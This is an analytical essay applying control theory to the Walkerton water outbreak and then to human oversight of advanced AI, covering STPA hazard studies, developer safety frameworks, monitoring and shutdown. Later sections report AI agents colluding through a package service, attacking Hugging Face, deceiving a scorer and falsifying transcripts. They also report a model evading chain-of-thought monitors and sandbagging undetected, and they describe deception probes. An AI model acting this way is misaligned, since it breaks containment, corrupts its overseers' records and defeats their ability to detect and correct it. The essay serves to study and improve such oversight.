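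Walkerton shows how long defects can last, since some of the utility's practices continued for two decades before heavy rain exposed them. But one disaster can't establish how often institutions fall short of the conditions. An analyst who starts from seven deaths will look for defects at every level and will probably find some. The ministry knew of other small water systems across Ontario that did not meet its standards, and a proper comparison would include towns with similar defects and no outbreak.

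### Safety managers as controllers

Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014) reached a similar set of conditions from experience in the power industry. In *Safety management*, they argue that successful control needs a system model, observability, controllability and a preference relation, which separates desired outcomes from undesired ones. They consider these conditions necessary, but don't think anyone can yet give sufficient conditions for the safety of a whole plant, because some unknown sequence of events might still cause an accident.

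Their preference relation is broader than Leveson's goal condition, because it can also include trade-offs between safety and money or time. Besides safe and hazardous states, they allow for states whose safety nobody has been able to decide. This may be more realistic for an organisation, since a plant manager can rarely say exactly how many experienced operators could leave before the night shift became unsafe.

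Applying control theory to an organisation requires defining its state. Wahlström and Rollenhagen suggest describing the state of people by their values, motivation and competence, and the state of organisations by their values, goals and structure. They then try out the four conditions on a small group that studies incidents at a plant and recommends changes. Auditors and senior managers are the controllers, and the group is the process they control.

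The results are mostly discouraging. Auditors compare the group's work with its instructions, so they have a very simple model of what makes the group effective. Senior managers can learn more, but they may need surveys and interviews. Wahlström and Rollenhagen find it "very doubtful" that anyone can fully observe the group's values, motivation and competence, although a simpler model might help. The preference relation is hard to define because both the number and the quality of reports matter.

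Controllability looks easier because the group produces reports that managers can act on, but the group's work achieves nothing if managers only file the reports. In Walkerton, for example, a local health inspector filed the 1998 inspection report because he assumed the ministry would deal with it.

Wahlström and Rollenhagen are even more sceptical about organisational culture, by which they mean shared norms, attitudes and habits. They write that trying to control it "may however be futile", because the four conditions are so hard to meet. Few models explain how culture affects risk, so managers don't know which aspects to measure. A regulator may take a few broken rules as evidence that a company's culture is getting worse, when they are only part of the normal variation in how people work.

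They recommend dividing a large system into parts small enough for people to check the models, and giving each part its own safety controls. They call each part a "small world", and the arrangement "polycentric control" when the parts can also pursue their own objectives. They admit there is no guarantee that the separate controllers will act in the interest of the whole system. For example, Walkerton's laboratory followed a rule of keeping a client's results confidential, which makes sense for a laboratory on its own.

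They base their case on argument and professional experience. They do not compare the accident records of organisations that do and don't meet the four conditions, so their paper gives reasons to check the conditions but does not estimate how much safer meeting them would make an organisation.

### Are institutions really controllers?

One can object that this stretches the word "controller" too far. A thermostat has one set point, a known sensor and a room that follows fixed physical laws, but nobody can write down comparable laws for how a ministry behaves. Wahlström and Rollenhagen, who support the comparison, concede that once safety models included people and organisations, researchers found it much harder to choose suitable state variables, and that the resulting models often rested more on belief than on evidence.

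Walkerton adds to the objection. An institution can have several goals at once and change which one it pursues, as Ontario did after an election in 1995. The people who act as its sensors may have reasons to mislead it, as Stan Koebel did. Unlike a thermostat, an institution can also take apart its own control loop to save money. Leveson draws Ontario's control structure as it should have been and as it was in 2000, and many of the feedback channels in the first diagram are missing or ineffective in the second.

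In Leveson's approach, a controller meets the model condition if its process model is complete enough for its own constraints, and in Walkerton each level had different constraints. The utility had to know how much chlorine remained in the water each day. The ministry didn't need that figure, but it had to know which wells were vulnerable and which utilities were breaking the rules. It didn't need equations for this, and most of the information was in its files or in the utility's records.

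Wahlström and Rollenhagen describe regulation similarly. A regulator usually lets a company choose how to satisfy a rule, as long as the plant stays within the desired states. The regulator must then be able to recognise those states, but does not need to know how to run the plant.

Leveson also recognizes that control structures can change over time. Walkerton's council assumed that the utility's commissioners were supervising its operations. They once had, but over the years they became more interested in budgets and less expert in water, and the council did not notice. A fixed diagram of who supervises whom would not have shown this change, so someone has to check periodically that each controller still does what the others expect.

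The reply is weaker on observability. The higher levels can manage with simple models, but they build those models from reports by the levels below. The ministry was right to ask whether the utility was fixing its problems, but it got the answer from the person responsible for those problems. A more detailed model would not have helped if the details had come from the same person.

In Walkerton, two sources outside the manager's control contradicted him. On 20 May a utility employee anonymously phoned the ministry's emergency centre to report the bad test results. The health unit also took its own water samples, which tested positive. Either would have been more useful a week earlier, but nobody outside the utility was routinely collecting samples, and the employee had no duty to call.

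## Who controls an advanced AI system, and do they meet the goal and action conditions?

An advanced AI system has several levels of controllers above it, as Walkerton's water supply did. Unlike the water supply, an AI system that writes software or operates a computer also issues commands, so it is a controller as well as a controlled process.

### The levels of control

Suppose a software engineer at an AI company asks an AI agent to fix a bug in the company's code. An agent is a model that can run commands and edit files without asking a person at every step. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) lists what each party in this situation can do. The engineer can give the agent new instructions, change its permissions or shut it down. The company's monitoring staff can also shut it down, or replace its output with that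 of a model they trust more. The table also covers the levels above them.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Code and computers | Writes code, runs commands | Error messages, test results |
| User | The agent | Gives instructions, changes permissions, shuts the agent down | Finished work and the agent's explanation of it |
| Monitoring staff | All agents in the company | Shut agents down, replace outputs, pass cases to managers | Alerts and summaries from automated monitors |
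| Management | Staff, training and releases | Starts and stops training, approves releases, restricts access, withdraws models | Test results, safety documents, incident reports |
| Outside evaluators | The developer, indirectly | Publish findings, recommend changes | Whatever models, code and data the developer lets them examine |
| Government | The developer | Passes laws, demands reports | Incident reports, summaries of risk |

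Of the controllers in the table, outside evaluators have the least power to act. OpenAI signed agreements with four of them on 16 November 2026, and some of the terms are quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi. The quoted terms cover what the evaluators may examine and publish, but don't give them the power to stop a training run.

The agent can also act on the levels above it, as if a contaminant in the Ontario case could change the chlorine readings. Carlucci and colleagues note that coding agents inside AI companies can read the code of their own safeguards and could try to change it.

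### What STPA studies have found

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's hazard analysis method, built on STAMP. Analysts decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and look for causes. An action can be unsafe because it is missing, harmful or badly timed, much as in Leveson's list. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the method can identify causes that less structured analyses may miss.

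In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) modelled a simple control structure in which one human controls a process that contains an AI system. They examined how the AI could cause each part of the control loop to fail. In one scenario, the controller lacks a safety constraint because regulators have set none, or have set one too vague to apply. In another, the AI has different goals from those its designers intended and obeys a stop command only if stopping does not interfere with its goals.

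Barrett and colleagues chose STAMP mainly because it models systems of people and technology as control structures and treats safety problems as a loss of control. They note that analysts have already applied STPA to cases where a controller manages something more capable than itself. A chief executive, for example, controls an organisation of thousands of people who together know far more than any one person. They concede that an AI system may act much faster than such an organisation and deceive on a larger scale, and they leave open whether their approach would work for systems far beyond today's.

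The study also leaves out most of the rows in the table above. It covers a system in operation, so it does not analyse training. It treats managers and regulators only as sources of constraints, and it excludes groups of interacting agents and people who deliberately undermine control.

Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a typical company from published safety policies, reports and laws, and derived eight hazards. Their analysis had three controllers (the oversight staff, the engineer and the coding agent), and the controlled process was the company's code. They found that the oversight staff could fail to give the shutdown command when an agent was producing harmful output, give it to an agent that was working normally, or give it too late. An agent could also keep writing code after the engineer told it to stop.

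They then had a language model generate about 250 scenarios that could lead to such actions, checked them, and had another copy of the model sort them into 35 types. A shutdown might come too late because the company's approval procedure is slow, because an alert waits in a queue, or because automated systems have already put the harmful code into use. In the last case, the harm occurs even if the staff give a correct command and the agent obeys it.

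No company gave them operational data, so they could not test whether or how often any of these scenarios happens, and they declined to rank the hazards by severity or likelihood. They also point out that other analysts working from the same documents would probably have drawn a different structure and derived different hazards.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats it as an open question whether STAMP's techniques need to change for AI models. Programmers wrote the instructions for the batch reactor in England, but an AI model learns most of its behaviour from examples. The paper also warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may take passing it as proof of safety. So the STPA studies are useful as lists of things to check, but they don't establish how safe any company is.

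### Are the constraints precise enough to enforce?

STPA analysts derive the constraints that serve as a controller's goal by inverting hazards. For example, the hazard "the agent has more permissions than its task requires" becomes a rule that the agent must not have the extra permissions. The table lists the eight hazards that Carlucci and colleagues derived. The right-hand column, inferred from their wording, shows what a company would still have to define before it could enforce each matching constraint.

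| Hazard | Still to define |
|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task requires | The minimum permissions for each task |
| Its output goes into use without effective independent checks | What makes a check effective and independent |
| Only automated filters handle critical monitoring data before people see it | Which data are critical |
| Safeguards do not match the AI's capability or autonomy | A way to compare safeguards with capability |
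| The task goes beyond what the company has validated | The limits of what it has validated |
| The AI acts faster than overseers can detect and intervene | How quickly harm becomes irreversible |
| The AI influences the tests, monitors or data used to judge it | What counts as influence |
| Other systems depend on the AI, so the company cannot shut it down safely | Which services must survive a shutdown |

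Permissions are the easiest of these to specify exactly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find the hazards and information flow control to enforce the constraints. Information flow control attaches labels to data and limits where labelled data can go. For example, a company could forbid an agent from sending email outside the company after it has read a confidential file. A program can check this rule without judging what the agent intends, but the method helps only with hazards that can be described as movements of data.

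The constraint on speed is less exact than it looks. Carlucci and colleagues require the delay in detection and intervention to be shorter than the AI's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a rate. What they need is probably this:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is irreversible

A company can measure the three times on the left. The time on the right depends on what the agent is doing, since an agent may take weeks to introduce a subtle flaw throughout a codebase but only seconds to delete a database.

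Of these constraints, developers' own safety frameworks address the one on matching safeguards to capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all require stronger security as models become more capable. If a model reaches a certain threshold, the developer must have certain safeguards. This rule has the right form for a safety constraint because it identifies a combination of capability and safeguards as hazardous. It is harder to apply, because a developer may not be sure whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's August 2026 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, mentions only "preliminary evidence" that its Astra model might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

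The companies that have to obey these frameworks also write them. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the threshold, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The managers who set the limits have a reason to relax them, because the safeguards cost money and take time (Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent). A rewrite can also make a rule stricter, and a company that learns something from an incident ought to change its rules.

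In February 2026, Anthropic changed its framework and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether the same model with the same safeguards leads to a pause might therefore depend on what a competitor has built. The new rule is closer to Wahlström and Rollenhagen's preference relation, which can trade safety against other things, than to Leveson's safety constraint.

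One defense of the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But the exception applies when competition is closest, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to cut corners. It also requires Anthropic to estimate how far ahead it is, and rivals don't publish everything they are working on.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a way round this problem by asking for industry-wide limits, so that cautious developers don't lose ground to others (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

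OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model has a perplexity of 8 if it always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, and 4 if it always gives it one in four. Perplexity is an exact number, but it doesn't measure danger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as reasoning in steps. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity and differ greatly in what they can do. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

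Developers set goals for the AI as well as for themselves. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. These values may guide a model in situations that nobody foresaw, but they don't specify which states are hazardous. OpenAI also accepts that its models don't yet fully reflect them, so overseers can't treat them as constraints that the system already enforces on itself.

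The clearest constraint in OpenAI's recent publications is that frontier models must train without live internet access. A model either can reach the internet or can't, so both people and programs can tell whether the rule has been broken. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI's system stops the work automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The rule is still hard to enforce. OpenAI had its own agents attack the barriers, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

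OpenAI has also started to change what happens by default. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a company should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. When training continues by default, safety depends on somebody noticing a problem and speaking up. The proposed rule would instead stop training until someone supplies the required evidence, like the old railway signal that dropped to the stop position when its cable broke. How much this helps depends on what counts as enough evidence, and OpenAI describes fully rigorous safety cases as "aspirational".

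Somebody also has to keep each constraint up to date. In the published documents that Carlucci and colleagues examined, companies describe mechanisms that control access, approve commands, test code and isolate agents, but do not say who writes the policies behind them. The researchers reason, without having observed it, that such policies might decay as staff grant exceptions and forget to withdraw them, or delete a monitoring rule because it has never caught anything. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken the policies. The companies may have policy owners whom they don't name in public.

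### What developers can do

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers has at least four strong actions, and they work at different stages.

| Action | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Further training | Saved copies of the model, and anything it did during the run |
| Refuse release | Use by customers | Use inside the company |
| Restrict access | Use by excluded people or for excluded tasks | Misuse by everyone else |
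| Withdraw a model | Further use | Work the model has already done |

In 2026, developers used several of these. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August, citing the breach and Astra's possible cyber capabilities.

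More models were affected the next month. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company was holding back another model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

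Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that the company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic also said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

These cases are good evidence that developers can affect the process, which is all that Leveson's wording requires. They also show that managers will sometimes put safety ahead of competitive advantage, since OpenAI complained that its September pause had put it at a disadvantage. None of the cases involved withdrawing a model that many customers already depended on, which would probably hurt a developer more than delaying a new one.

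They also do not show that developers can act in time. *Deviant Machines* (2026) dates the Hugging Face intrusion to 10–12 July and reports that OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. During the intrusion and the eight days after it, OpenAI had the power to shut the agents down but did not know that it needed to.

The company has since made the last step much faster. IT之家 describes a "Control Room" that stops further model output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is in the computers that run the models, so each research project does not need its own shutdown procedure. This addresses one type of scenario that Carlucci and colleagues list, in which a shutdown depends on the program it is meant to end. It may not address another, in which programs the agent has already started keep running after the agent stops.

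Thirty-five seconds is also a small part of the total delay if detection is slow. Carlucci and colleagues cite an OpenAI report from March 2026 in which human review came about 30 minutes after an interaction ended. Suppose an agent does something harmful one minute into an hour-long task, and the monitor receives the record only when the task ends. A reviewer would learn of it 89 minutes after the event, and the 35 seconds would add less than one per cent to that. Automatic stops remove the wait for a reviewer, but only for violations a program can detect, such as a connection to the internet.

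A controller can also end a safe action too soon. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing flaws that its own agents had found. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. The pause may well have been long enough, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI decided both when to stop and what would justify starting again.

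It is also unclear who inside a company has the authority to pause a model. Carlucci and colleagues found that published frameworks describe an authority to pause or restrict a model already in use, but don't name anyone who holds it. The frameworks do name an executive who can allow temporary internal use before a full audit. The researchers conclude that companies have specified the power to expand deployment but not the power to contract it, which is slightly too strong, because their own table shows that the same executive can restrict deployment when deciding how far to scale a model. The gap they identify arises later, when a model is in use and someone begins to doubt it.

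The pauses of 2026 show that somebody at OpenAI and Anthropic could order a pause. Naming that person would still matter in a less obvious case, where the evidence is mixed and each manager can wait for another to act. Two departments at the steel plant Leplat described waited for each other in this way over a broken signal.

### When the weights are public

All of these actions depend on the developer having the only copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. If the developer keeps the weights private, every request goes through its computers, where it can refuse the request, record it or switch the model off. If it publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can download them and run the model on their own machines.

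Once a developer has published a model for others to download, it cannot withdraw the model, because it cannot delete their copies. It cannot restrict access either. A licence that forbids certain uses only constrains people who obey it or whom a court can reach. Stopping a training run affects only the next model. Users can also train the published model further, which may remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

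Refusing release is the only action that still works. A developer that is unsure about a private model can release it to a few customers, watch what happens and change its mind. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to find any serious problem first. After publication, it is in the same position as the driver of the car two metres from the wall, who can no longer prevent a crash even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

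Each copy of a published model still has a controller. A business that runs the model can set its own limits and switch its copy off, and a hosting company can do the same for its customers. But no one can switch off every copy, so no controller meets the action condition for a constraint that nobody use the model for a particular purpose. This matters less for a model that could not do serious harm, whoever runs it. Published weights also let independent researchers study a model without the developer's permission, and the knowledge gained may partly make up for the lost power to act.

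Theft has the same effect as publication, except that the developer may not know it has happened. Carlucci and colleagues list the protections that AI companies describe, including limits on how much data can leave an employee's device and a rule that several people must approve access to the most sensitive assets. According to the Anthropic reports they rely on most, these protections are meant to stop criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but not skilled insiders or state intelligence services.

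## Can overseers observe the state of an advanced AI system?

During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's computers recorded what its agents did, and staff who read the records in time could have stopped the agents. Whether OpenAI met the observability condition therefore depends partly on what counts as ascertaining the state of an AI system.

In Kalman's sense, the state is easy to obtain. It consists of the model's weights, the text it has processed so far, and the condition of any computers it is using. A developer has an exact copy of the weights and can store the rest, whereas no chemical engineer can store the full state of a reactor. But safety constraints concern things like whether an agent will break out of its network, and nobody can yet calculate that from the weights.

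### Activity, capability and disposition

Overseers need to know what a system is doing (its activity), what it can do (its capability) and what it would do in situations it has not yet faced (its disposition). A bank needs to know the same things about a new cashier. A camera records what the cashier does and an exam tests what the cashier can do, but the bank has to infer what the cashier would do alone with an open vault.

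| Kind of state | Example | How overseers find out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | An agent is copying a confidential file | They record it |
| Capability | A model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software | They infer it from tests |
| Disposition | An agent would break into another company's systems to finish a task | They infer it from tests, written reasoning and readings of the model's internals |

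The constraint determines which of these an overseer needs. A program enforcing a ban on internet access only has to detect a connection, but a developer applying a capability threshold has to know what the model can do, including things it has never done. Disposition matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing the weights, because the developer has to decide before the dangerous situation arises.

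### Action logs

An action log directly records the commands an agent issues and the results it gets back. Software activity is unusually easy to record because every command passes through a computer that can store a copy. Developers can also rerun the same model from the same starting point, which is impossible with a human operator such as Walkerton's utility manager.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and restored each conversation up to the last turn. Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each completed that turn while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking the user, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. A judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose Astra's simulated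 one 42.6 per cent of the time. The simulation was therefore fairly realistic, since 50 per cent would mean the judge could not tell them apart.

An action log can still fail to show why an agent acted. OpenAI expects a monitor that sees only actions to catch many highly destructive actions. But if a model does poor work on safety research, the log may look the same whether the model could not do better or chose not to. In that case, overseers cannot observe the model's state, because two different states produce the same log.

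Logs can also have gaps. The monitoring schemes that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed from public documents flag suspicious activity automatically, then filter and summarise it, and people read a minority of cases in depth. The researchers found that the monitoring excluded some categories of code and questioned whether human reviewers could keep up with the volume of changes.

An agent with enough access to a computer may be able to alter the record too. Three researchers who studied the Hugging Face incident found false entries in about 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts. All the ones they noticed were small, easily spotted tests, but they could not rule out subtler changes. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and neither report explains the difference.

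### The Hugging Face incident

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research report on six days they spent at OpenAI. The company had been testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Most of the agents in these tests ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

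About 1,200 agents discovered they could leave messages for each other in a service meant for installing software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

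OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the break-in to 11–13 July, but the company had received relevant signals weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and staff traced this to the cyber tests | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
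| 5 July | After the package service crashed, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to it | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |
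| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones taken from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

The sensors had therefore worked at least three times before the attack. On 27 June the staff found out that agents were using the package service as a message board. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of this at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

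OpenAI arguably met the observability condition as Leveson words it, just as the Ministry of the Environment did before the Walkerton outbreak. But OpenAI's staff seem to have lacked a process model in which agents leaving each other notes could lead to an attack on another company.

The discovery also involved some luck. The alert on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and this activity had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

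Barrett and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. The incident had elements of both. The agents got round barriers and tampered with records, and people received an alert, investigated it and let the test continue.

Even with all the records, working out what had happened was slow. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, more than 30 years of full-time work. The researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they found were often unreliable.

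The incident is also good evidence of how much software can record. Although hundreds of agents had spent days trying to manipulate their environment, and some had gained administrator access, Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the main message board. Few accident investigators have such a complete record, but OpenAI needed to understand the record in June.

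### Chain of thought

Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer or act. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, much as a person does long division on paper. If a task is too hard for the model to do without such notes, a monitor that reads them may learn what the model is trying to do. The monitor is usually another AI model.

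In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about deceiving the automatic scorer. Many wanted to alter the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in altering their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so the agents had no experience of anyone grading that text.

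OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Before the incident, it had focused its monitoring on its own staff's coding work and covered research tests less. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote. But OpenAI made it after improving its methods with hindsight, and Wijk and colleagues did not check it.

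An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough to limit the damage.

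### Does the text reflect the reasoning?

A model's chain of thought can leave out what led to its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. In cases where a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

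Later that year, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

OpenAI measured this by having one model perform tasks and a second model, the monitor, answer questions about what the first had done. In some tests, the researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to judge whether the change had influenced the first model's answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps the model had taken, or detect a property of the result, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding problem.

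The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor detects and the share of negative cases it correctly clears. One simple way to combine them is to multiply:

score = (share of positive cases detected) × (share of negative cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest runs scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears no honest runs.

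| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the chain of thought was long |
| Actions only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which were sometimes empty or nearly so. That makes the sensor less informative, but an overseer can at least tell that text is missing. A test with health questions gave a more worrying result. A change to the question influenced Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reasonable explanation that seemed unrelated to the change, so a reader would have seen no sign of the real influence. Yet Astra's final answers in the same test mentioned the change more often than Sol's did.

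The better score for actions also doesn't necessarily mean that Astra tried less to hide what it was doing. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully. OpenAI writes that Astra "did not have lower obfuscation intent".

OpenAI also tested how well the models could control their chains of thought when told to, for example by writing only in lowercase. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent. In one case, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

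That answer did not depend on any visible reasoning, so reading the text could not have revealed how Astra reached it. OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which suggest that such tasks, measured by how long they take a person, may now be about ten times as long.

OpenAI gives two reasons not to conclude that the method has failed: most of the bad results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, and Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so harmful tasks that require a lot of reasoning should still leave traces.

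The first reason has exceptions. OpenAI also reports that in some cases Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it was aware of being monitored. And if a monitor helped count the broken rules, a model might have a lower count merely because it is harder to monitor. The second reason depends on which tasks need written reasoning, and this is changing.

It is unclear why Astra became harder to monitor. Its ability to control its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI is fairly confident that the training did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly. OpenAI is also quite confident that Astra's new architecture did not cause the increase. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) explains that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass calculations through the same layers several times, so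 the model can do more work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. The prediction is based on a short trend, but OpenAI's view is similar. It expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are safe, but it does not specify the limit.

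### Readings of internal activations

Overseers can also try to measure what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it calculates large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that looks for a pattern in them. To build one, researchers collect examples with a known label, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the activations for each. They then choose weights so that the following score is high for one group and low for the other:

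score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations and w₁ to wₙ are the probe's weights. If the score for a new answer is above some threshold, the probe raises an alarm. It can do this even if the model has written no chain of thought.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading. When the threshold was set so that the probe wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

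Suppose a model gives a million answers and 100 of them are deceptive. The probe would catch at least 95 of these, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about one in a hundred flagged answers would be deceptive. This is good enough for choosing which answers to examine more closely, but not for shutting down an agent after every alarm.

A probe's reading also depends on the examples researchers used to train it. They can label an answer as deceptive when they told the model to lie, but the pattern the probe learns from such answers may not appear when a model deceives someone without being told to. The probe may also respond to something that often accompanies deception, such as a story about crime. Testing on different kinds of deception reduces this risk, but researchers can't include a kind that nobody has thought of.

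If developers train a model to keep a probe's score low, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to deceive them using activations the probe doesn't detect. The probe's score would be low in both cases. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as one possible alternative to chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Behavioural tests

In a behavioural test, an overseer gives a model a task or a situation and records what it does. This is the main way to measure capability, and the result is more reliable when the model succeeds, for example by breaking into a well-protected test system. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have needed better tools or more time, or have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag, Astra could do so without being detected, even by monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

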